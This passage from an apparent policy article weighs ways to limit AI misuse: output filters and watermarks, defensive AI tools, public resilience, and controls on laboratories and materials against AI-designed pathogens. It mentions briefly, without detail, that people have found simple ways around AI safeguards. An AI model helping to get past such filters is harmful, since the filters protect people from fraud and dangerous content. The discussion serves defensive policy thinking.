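- **Filters and watermarks.** Developers could build in filters that block harmful output, or hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. But the script for a fraudulent phone call may look much like an ordinary sales call, and people have found simple ways around such safeguards.
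- **Defensive AI.** Automated tools can detect cloned voices or repair software flaws. They would help less against a new pathogen, because making and distributing a vaccine could be much harder than designing the pathogen.
- **Resilience.** Schools and public agencies could teach people to recognize deception, and governments could protect the materials that an attack requires. Someone with an AI-designed virus would still need a laboratory to make it.

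Controls on laboratories and materials depend least on scarce chips, because cheaper tokens don't make a laboratory easier to get. Puri warns that finding the right points to protect would require cooperation across many industries and money that governments have yet to provide. These controls also do nothing against fraud or propaganda, which need no special materials.
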